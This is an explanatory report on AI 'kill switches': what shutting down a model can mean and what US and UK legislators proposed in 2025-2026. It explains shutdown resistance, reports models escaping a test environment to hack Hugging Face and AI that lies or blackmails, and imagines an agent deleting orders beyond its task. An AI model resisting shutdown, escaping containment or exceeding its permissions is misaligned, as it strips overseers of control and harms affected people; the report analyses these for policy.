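# What legislators say about shutting down AI, and how well it matches the technical evidence

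## What does it mean to shut an AI system down?

Politicians and journalists use "kill switch" to mean any way of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly. In 2026 elected officials in the United States and Britain spoke publicly about losing control of advanced AI, as some had in earlier years, and two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, put the phrase in the title of a bill. People use it for acts as different as closing a single conversation and stopping every copy of a program in the world, although the phrase suggests one device with one effect. An act that solves one problem can leave another unsolved. Distinguishing these acts requires some knowledge of what an AI system consists of and where it runs.

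### Weights, training and inference

A product such as ChatGPT is built around a model, which is physically a file of numbers. Engineers call the numbers weights, because each one sets the strength of a connection in a network that loosely resembles nerve cells. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. For a leading model, the first stage of this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

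Once training ends, the file of weights can sit unused on a disk. It has effects only when someone loads it into a computer's memory and runs it, which engineers call inference. During inference, the chips combine a user's words with the weights to calculate a reply. Stopping inference doesn't damage the file, so whoever holds it can start again later. Copying the file copies the whole model. Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare (2026) that weights "allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy."

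Most users never have a copy of the file. It stays in a data centre, a large collection of networked computers that belongs to the developer or to a company that rents out machines. Users send requests there over the internet, through an app or through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. The developer can refuse any of these requests. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, guidance from the British industry body NEPIC, warns businesses that even if a model is hosted in the UK, the provider can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

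Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, models that nobody can recall will be able to do much of what today's most capable models can do in about a year. A developer also could not recall a closed model's weights if they were stolen, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

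Developers also run models that the public never sees, or has not seen yet. Taking a product off the market does not stop this internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model plus software that acts on the model's output. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The model's output names a tool and an instruction for it. The software executes the instruction and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping machines, says such a system "does not merely describe an action but takes it." Some agents propose each step for a person to approve, while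 others run continuously and a person can at most override them.

Before giving an agent real tools, developers usually try it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside. They also use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Neither precaution determines what happens after release, when an agent's activity may be spread over several owners' machines. The model may run in the developer's data centre and the loop that calls it on a customer's server, while its actions change records in somebody else's database.

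### What "shutting down" can mean

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that one big switch shuts off all the machines in a factory, but that for AI the idea is "more of an aspiration than a reality." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. People use the word "shutdown" for at least eight different acts.

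| Act | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one conversation or agent run | One task | Every other task, including any that the agent has started elsewhere |
| Blocking a user or account | That customer's use of the service | Everyone else's use |
| Withdrawing a model from the public | Outside use through the developer's service | The developer's own use, and copies in other hands |
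| Stopping internal use | The developer's own agents and experiments | The public service, and copies in other hands |
| Halting a training run | The making of a new model | All finished models |
| Cutting power to a data centre | Everything on those machines, AI or not | The same model in other data centres |
| Deleting the weights | Future starts from that file | Other copies, and any copy already in a computer's memory |
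| Stopping every copy in the world | All inference with that model | Other models, and ordinary programs that the system has set going |

Throttling is milder than all of these: it slows a system or limits its users or computing power without stopping it. Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), makes several of these distinctions. It lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending a particular account and shutting the technology down as separate abilities a company must have, and includes throttling among the milder measures for regulators to consider. The accompanying press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), shortens this to the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down." Neither text says what "shut down" adds once a company has stopped inference and cut off its users.

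"Shutting down AI" can also have a political meaning. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" meant having the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI development if the political will arises. The testimony, on openparliament.ca, concerns a whole industry and agreements between countries, not a literal button.

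### One agent, eight stops

Imagine a mail-order furniture company that rents a model from its developer and uses it to build a customer-service agent with permission to read and edit the order database. A customer asks the agent to remove a duplicate order, and it starts deleting every order that shares a surname with another.

A technician can stop the deletions by ending the agent's run, if that run is the only one. The deletions will continue if the agent has already handed the job to a second agent, or scheduled an ordinary script, which involves no AI, to work through the list overnight. Cancelling the credentials that give access to the database is more reliable, and it doesn't shut down any model. Axios describes a commercial product that works in a similar way, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company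 account and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Perez calls revoking a system's identity and authorisations a hard stop, and taking away only its permissions or tools a soft stop. Stops enforced by the chips that run the model are a separate form.

Blocking the customer who wrote in achieves nothing, since the request has already arrived. If the developer blocks the furniture company's account, the loop receives no more replies from the model and the agent halts, along with everything else the company uses the model for. Withdrawing the model from the public also halts the agent, but it cuts off all the developer's other customers too. That is out of proportion to a problem with one firm's database, though developers do sometimes withdraw models. Anthropic withdrew two from all users in June 2026, after a US government order to bar foreign nationals that it had no way to apply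 user by user.

Stopping the developer's internal use or halting its current training run would not save any of the furniture company's orders. Those measures address other dangers, such as an agent misbehaving inside the developer's own network or a future model that nobody should finish. Cutting power to a data center helps only if the company's requests happen to go there, and it also shuts down everything else running in the building.

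In this case, deleting the weights is among the least useful actions on the list, although it sounds the most final. The chips already hold a copy in memory, so the agent can keep running until someone also ends the program, and other copies of the file may survive. Investigators would also lose the weights, which they need to examine. Under the House bill, a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights and the telemetry, the running record of what the system did.

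Stopping every copy in the world would work, but it would be grossly disproportionate. For a closed model that nobody has stolen, the developer could at least attempt it. If the furniture company had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, the company could still shut down its own copy, but the developer could do nothing, and no one would have a list of the other copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between systems inside and outside data centres. Shutdown is technically fairly straightforward while a system stays inside them, but once it is outside, the authorities must first find out which hardware it is running on.

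None of the eight stops restores a deleted order, which only a backup can do. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the power to interrupt a harmful process separately from the power to recover afterwards.

### Having a switch, and what the system does about it

The furniture company's agent did nothing to keep itself running. If a system might resist being stopped, there are two questions, which public debate often merges. The first is whether operators have the equipment and access to stop the system, and the second is whether it would act to prevent them from doing so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates the two. It defines an off-switch as a mechanism for the effective shutdown of a system, identifies building and integrating reliable mechanisms as the main difficulty, and treats systems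 that act against their own shutdown as an additional problem.

The usual argument for why an AI system would resist shutdown is that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so disabling the switch becomes a step towards the goal, just as opening the kitchen door is. The robot doesn't need to feel fear or want to live. The argument covers systems that pursue goals and can work out such steps, and how far it describes the models of 2026 is an empirical question. Researchers call this behaviour shutdown resistance. The opposite property, corrigibility, means that a system lets its operators correct it or switch it off without obstruction.

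The two questions can have different answers in the same case. How the furniture company's agent behaves towards the stop control hardly matters if the control sits on a machine the agent cannot reach, but it matters a great deal if the agent's permissions extend to the server that hosts the control. Even a perfectly corrigible model cannot be stopped if nobody can find the hardware it runs on. A law that requires companies to install switches addresses the means of stopping a system but does not make the system corrigible. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

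Shutting down an AI system also requires someone with the legal authority to do it. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and looked at those where a stop was possible but absent. Legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, while technical capacity was mostly what was missing for physical harms and for agents.

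### Loss of control and superintelligence

In ordinary use, loss of control means any situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Written definitions differ widely in how severe the situation must be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026, five months before the incident that prompted the House bill, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities but not at the necessary level. They also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

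The bill's definition is much broader. Under it, a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs whenever a covered system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Control does not have to be hard to regain. The furniture company's agent might qualify if it ran on a large enough model, even if a technician could stop it with one click. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether a "loss of control" has occurred if they use different definitions.

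Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all such work. Some politicians and laws use "superintelligence" more loosely. Loss of control does not depend on superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

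Legislators took up the subject in 2026 largely because of that summer's incidents and the public alarm that followed. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after a series of "rogue" AI incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had got out of control, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). By September, people in the industry were raising the idea too. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had floated making kill switches mandatory.

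## What have members of the US Congress said about shutting AI down?

Three years before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard a proposal for a legally required kill switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in July 2023 that developers should have to use one if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. The subcommittee's chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had taken a narrower view of the danger at a May hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then said Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

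That September Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate, began a series of closed meetings on AI with lawmakers and technology executives. The meetings produced a roadmap, but Congress has since passed no legislation to put guardrails on AI development, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

### Loss of control enters the record in 2025

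In June 2025 the House select committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its senior Democrat, said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it is safe. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question was about a danger that would remain whichever country led in AI, whereas most discussion of China and AI in Congress is about which country will lead.

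Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. He then tried to bar states that accepted certain federal money for AI infrastructure from regulating AI for ten years. Engadget's *Senate votes against curbing state-level AI regulation* reports that the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The vote was about who may regulate AI, so a senator could have voted to remove the provision without believing that anyone would ever lose control of AI.

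Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025 to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens by mentioning risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. A separate bill about chatbots and children concerns harm from products that work more or less as their makers built them. During committee work on that bill, Blumenthal said that nobody could trust AI companies to "have a conscience and follow the dictates of that conscience," as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Hawley said that chatbots used fake empathy on children and encouraged suicide.

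### Sanders asks for a pause in building

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, gave a long floor speech on AI on 25 February 2026. He began by warning that superintelligent AI could become independent of people and that "human beings could actually lose control over the planet" (Congressional Record, 2026). He then spent most of the speech on work and wealth.

Sanders's argument about work relied heavily on the industry's own forecasts. He quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs, and the view of Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. He also cited a report he had issued as the senior member of his party's side on the Senate's labour committee. It found that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He conceded that the executives might be exaggerating,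 but thought that people should listen to them carefully. That advice fits poorly with the rest of the speech, which describes the same executives as pursuing AI to increase their wealth and power, because companies that are raising money have reasons to describe their products as world-changing.

Near the end, Sanders returned to the question of control. He said that many experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, had told him there was a real chance of people losing control to AI. "I am not a computer scientist," he said, but he saw a danger because the people who build AI acknowledge that they do not fully understand how it makes decisions. He also said that AI could already lie, cheat and "even blackmail."

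If developers don't understand how a system reaches its decisions, there is good reason to doubt their assurances that it is safe, but that doesn't show the system will escape. Bengio, Clare and colleagues set three conditions for a loss of control, which are that a system has the ability, the tendency and the opportunity to undermine human control. Sanders's examples of lying and blackmail are relevant to the tendency. He said little about ability or opportunity, beyond expecting AI to be "far, far, far smarter" in a decade.

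Sanders called for a halt to new AI data centres and promised to introduce legislation for it soon. He said the halt would give "democracy a chance to catch up" and allow time to work out how to make AI safe, protect workers and keep electricity prices down. He cited a Meta data centre under construction in Louisiana that would use as much power as 1.2 million homes. The halt would not switch off anything already running. It would limit the computing power available for larger models and for more copies of existing ones, but developers could continue training models in their existing data centres.

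Sanders also rejected Cruz's argument from competition. He said the country should not race China or anyone else to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet." No colleague replied on the floor, and the Senate turned to routine business.

### Lieu, Moran and the July incident

In late June 2026 Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The subject became news in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July Moran and Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

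In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said, "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," and gave financial transactions, transport systems and cyber operations as examples. Lieu, who noted that he majored in computer science, then said powerful systems could "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention." He wanted companies to have kill switches and the federal government to have clear authority to order their use.

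Moran took a different tone, saying "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." He described stewardship as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build." His statement does not suggest that a system might resist human control. A member who considers extinction far-fetched could endorse it, which may help a bill that needs votes from both parties.

The press release also combines two different problems. In the OpenAI incident, models did something that nobody had asked them to do. In the June withdrawal of two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, for which the Commerce Department had, in the release's word, "awkwardly" used an export law, the worry was what people might do with the models. A switch can stop both, but the person deciding whether to use it needs signs that a system is disobeying its operators in the first case, and signs that its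 safeguards won't keep dangerous users out in the second.

Two weeks later, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to act in 2026 because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies." His office posted the interview as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By then, Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other firms during security tests.

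Lieu denied that the bill would slow innovation and compared it with crash testing for cars. The bill as he described it is more like a recall. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them, but he said the bill lets companies build as they like and applies once a finished model turns out to have a catastrophic flaw.

He acknowledged that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because people download them and change whatever they want. He described the difficulty correctly. He did not rule out including these models in an alert system later. For now, the bill does not apply to models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which officials were then discussing whether to restrict.

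Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nextgov/FCW that the July attack on Hugging Face could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. "Congress is struggling to keep up," she said. Trahan had recently introduced the FRONTIER AI Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

### The executives' calls and a crowded September

On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they described as legislation "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The description combines Sanders's concerns about who owns the technology and whether anyone can govern it. On 23 September, lawmakers presented legislation that would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of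 Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Seven months earlier, Sanders had called for a pause on data center construction.

Between those dates, industry leaders asked for restraint. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei said that the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Musk added his support, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, raised the possibility of mandatory kill switches that month. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation in this way.

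The executives were asking for two different things, since slowing development concerns systems that do not exist yet and a kill switch is for existing ones. A senator who wanted to act on their advice would still have had to decide whether to pursue one or both.

Senators were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Blocking a model before release avoids the difficulty of withdrawing it from millions of users, but the developer could still be running it internally. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to override state AI laws the year before, but this draft offered federal rules in exchange.

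Few members expected any of it to pass soon. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, told the Associated Press that Congress had not finished its work on election security and the budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Both were talking about Congress's lack of time before the November elections and its failure to act early, and neither rejected the case for a law.

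### Kennedy, Paul and one objection

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought he had found a bill narrow enough to pass. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch that companies would control and the government would have no role in operating. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that wider AI legislation "would be impossible" before the elections, and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress. On Wednesday 16 September he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent.

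The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. A senator asks for something, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the request is granted. Right after Sanders's speech in February, for instance, Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked to move to other business, and the presiding officer answered, "Without objection, it is so ordered." A bill can pass the same way, without a debate or a recorded vote. A single objection ends the attempt but does not defeat the bill. Its sponsor can ask again or take the ordinary route through a committee and the floor, where ending a debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

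Because one senator can block so much, senators use objections to bargain. According to the Congressional Record for 29 April 2026, the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul wanted to pass a bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky. A colleague offered to drop an objection to it if Paul would lift his own hold, a standing notice that he would object, on what the colleague called the "Spy Fridge" bill. The colleague said the other 99 senators all supported that bill.

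On 16 September, Paul alone blocked the bill by objecting to Kennedy's request. Kennedy announced in a press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, that the Senate had blocked it, and much of the press wrote the same. The episode does not show how many other senators would have voted for the bill.

*US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), an Anadolu report in The Express Tribune that draws on The Hill, covers both men's arguments. Kennedy said that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States should have to include a kill switch. His worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps design a better successor, which then designs a better one still, faster than people can supervise. He warned that this could produce a model operating beyond effective human control. He said he wanted to balance innovation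 and public safety.

Paul answered that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another congressional study could mean more delay. Paul also warned that Congress could kill innovation if it acted in haste, according to a Turkish-language report by Anadolu Ajansı. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy."

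Paul's complaint about procedure is hard to dismiss. Unanimous consent would have let the Senate impose a new duty on a whole industry without giving senators a chance to hear witnesses or amend the text on the floor. His offer of a committee to study the risks of superintelligence also implied that those risks were not plainly imaginary. But recent history supported Kennedy, since Schumer's meetings three years earlier had not led to a law. A committee with a fixed deadline might have met both objections.

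Paul's prescription example is weaker than it sounds. Kennedy spoke of people who sell advanced models, so the duty to install a shutdown switch would fall on the model's developer, not on a doctor who uses software built on it. Paul could have asked instead what happens at the doctor's practice when a developer uses its switch. Any program that depends on the model also stops, and a hospital then needs another way to check its prescriptions. A narrower definition of "advanced" would answer Paul's question but would not solve this problem.

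Kennedy's remedy addresses only part of what he fears. A company can switch off a system that its engineers can still reach, but the switch might no longer work if self-improvement had already carried the system beyond effective human control. Someone would have to use it before then, on evidence that might be ambiguous. As Kennedy described the bill, the company would make that decision, and it would be giving up its most valuable product. Lieu and Moran's version also lets the government order a shutdown, so at least the decision would not rest with the company alone.

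Kennedy did not blame Paul alone. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News.

### Republicans who call the danger overstated

Two days before Kennedy's request, the Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." In *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Lower (2026) reported that Republican leaders also regarded the alarm as a political hoax and urged calm and dialogue. Lower called this a happy consensus.

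The record shows no consensus. Kennedy, Hawley, Moran and Obernolte are all Republicans, and each had sponsored or cosponsored a bill on advanced AI. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favoured stricter regulation but that lawmakers were "all over the map," even within their own parties. Paul objected to legislating before Congress understood the subject. That objection would hold whether the danger turned out to be large or small, so he does not fit neatly into the "hoax" camp.

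Someone can believe that advanced AI might escape control and still think it would be worse for China to build it first. Tokuda's question addressed that position, since an escaped system would threaten both countries. A kill switch is easier to reconcile with the race with China than a ban is, because it lets development continue. That may explain why Moran could pair his bill with a statement that AI should keep advancing, and why Sanders, who wanted development to stop, had to reject the race altogether.

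### What each speaker fears and asks for

Members of Congress use "losing control" and "kill switch" to describe quite different worries. The table lists the main danger each member named and the main response they wanted.

| Member | Danger named | What the member asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders (independent, Vermont), joined by Casar (Democrat, Texas) in September | Machines beyond human control and, for Sanders, human extinction; the power of AI companies and their owners | First a halt to new data centres, later a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department |
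| Lieu (Democrat, California) | Agents that malfunction; systems that resist people; models with weak safeguards | Shutdown ability at companies, and federal power to order its use |
| Moran (Republican, Texas) | People losing the capability to control what they build | The same bill, and compulsory incident reports |
| Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) | A series of escalating accidents | Federal legislation on frontier AI |
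| Kennedy (Republican, Louisiana) | A self-improving system beyond effective control | A switch that companies control |
| Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) | Risks to security, the public and workers; companies that put profit before children | Federal evaluation of advanced systems; limits on chatbots for minors |
| Paul (Republican, Kentucky) | Hasty rules that damage innovation | A bipartisan committee to study the risks first |
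| Cruz (Republican, Texas) | Regulation that lets China get ahead | A ten-year bar on state AI rules |

Sanders and Kennedy are the furthest apart politically, but they describe much the same catastrophe. They disagree about whether anyone can safely build a system capable of causing it. Kennedy would let companies build one if they had a way to stop it, while Sanders would ban building it at all. If a sufficiently capable system could get around its off-switch, only a ban would address the danger, and only if the government could enforce it and other countries did the same. But a ban would give up a great deal for little extra safety if off-switches work.

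Lieu and Kennedy both want a shutdown switch but disagree about who may use it. If an agent malfunctions, the company is the obvious choice to shut it down, because it will usually notice first and wants the fault fixed. The case for a government order is stronger when the company gains from keeping the system running, which is the situation that worries Sanders and Blumenthal. Neither was speaking about Lieu's bill, but their distrust of the companies is an argument for the half of it that gives the federal government a role.

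Lieu was the only one of these members to cite resistance by the system itself as one of his reasons for a switch. But he asked for equipment and legal authority, not proof that a model is corrigible.

### Where federal action stood in December 2026

One AI bill that did advance in the Senate was the GUARD Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on chatbots and children. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0, and the committee's version went to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). Members of both parties could point to particular children whom chatbots had harmed, and they could vote for the bill without agreeing about superintelligence.

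The shutdown bills appear to have stalled. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) described the September objection as the latest case of Congress trying and failing to advance AI legislation. As far as press coverage shows, neither chamber had voted on the Kennedy bill, the Lieu–Moran bill or the Sanders ban by early December.

The White House instead sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a tested way to shut down a model,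 but the reported commitments cover safety teams and audits, and an auditor cannot order anyone to stop a model.

The accord's name can mislead. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The administration's term therefore covers even a program that sorts mail, while Sanders means machines smarter than people when he proposes to ban superintelligence.

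Trump had softened somewhat by November, saying he did not mind guardrails provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg. A shutdown law would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. It would also need to pass quickly, because bills lapse if they haven't passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

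## What have British and European legislators said and proposed?

The two American kill-switch bills would require the company behind a model to install a switch. In Britain, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tried to place that duty on the data centre where the model runs, by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The government bill updates the 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health.

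The bill already brought data centres under those rules, so Sobel needed only one new clause to add a power to close the centres. During committee debate in February 2026, the government said that medium and large centres serving outside customers, and very large ones that a company runs for itself, would have to manage risks and report to Ofcom, the communications regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

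### What new clause 12 would have allowed

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, make regulations to take "last-resort powers" to shut down a whole data centre or an AI system running in one. But under the clause, regulations "may" confer these powers; they don't have to. Even if Parliament had passed it, ministers would have had no shutdown powers under it until one chose to make the regulations.

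The minister could give the order only in an "AI security or operational emergency", and would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system, which broadly means the computers that essential services depend on.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it.
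- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

If an agent running in a data centre outside London broke into the networks of several large hospitals and started locking staff out, all three conditions would probably be met. It wouldn't matter whether a criminal told the agent to do this or it acted unprompted, because the clause covers "autonomous or non-autonomous means". If the agent locked the staff of one dental practice out of their files, the third condition would not be met. If it ran in a data centre in Virginia, there would be no building in Britain for a minister to close.

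A risk is "catastrophic" here if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any one of three harms: large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is fairly modest, since a long failure of the electricity supply could qualify even if nobody was likely to die.

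The minister would have seven days after giving an order to report the reasons to Parliament, and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. The regulations would also have to put duties on data centres that train or run AI. Operators would need equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the minister's order, and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be an offence, and if the minister reasonably believed someone was breaking them or about to, officials could get powers to close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to order compensation.

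These duties may be the most useful part of the clause. A minister with a legal power but no preparation would have to work out during an attack whom to call, how that person could verify the request, and which machines to stop. An exercise would expose these problems beforehand.

By 3 June, eleven MPs had added their names to Sobel's. Seven were Labour members: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The other four were two Conservatives, Sir Desmond Swayne and the former science minister George Freeman; Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru; and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. The group is politically broad but small for a House of 650 MPs.

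### Does the clause define superintelligence?

ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with Sobel on the amendment, claims in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause legally defines the word as AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The group thinks this could be the first law anywhere to define the term.

The text does not support this, because the clause's list of definitions does not include superintelligence. ControlAI quotes from the end of the clause, which requires the minister to report to Parliament every six months on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies. One of the causes to consider is the development of systems with those three abilities, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". Superintelligent systems are therefore one example of a wider group, and the shutdown power does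 not depend on the term. The clause also does not specify who must describe a system that way.

### Sobel's "big red button"

On 2 June, Sobel made the case for the clause in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic under discussion. The debate was about preparing for national emergencies, and about half of Sobel's speech concerned nature and the climate. On AI, he said Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency in our country". He said most people would be surprised to learn that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangers them (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

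Sobel said the power would cover AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. ControlAI reports that he told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". He said ministers could use the power where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". His clause is narrower than he described. It allows ministers to act on future harm, but only if a computer system has already been compromised. It also counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if someone has made it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model in a British data centre, including a superintelligent one, or use it only internally, without giving ministers grounds to intervene under the clause.

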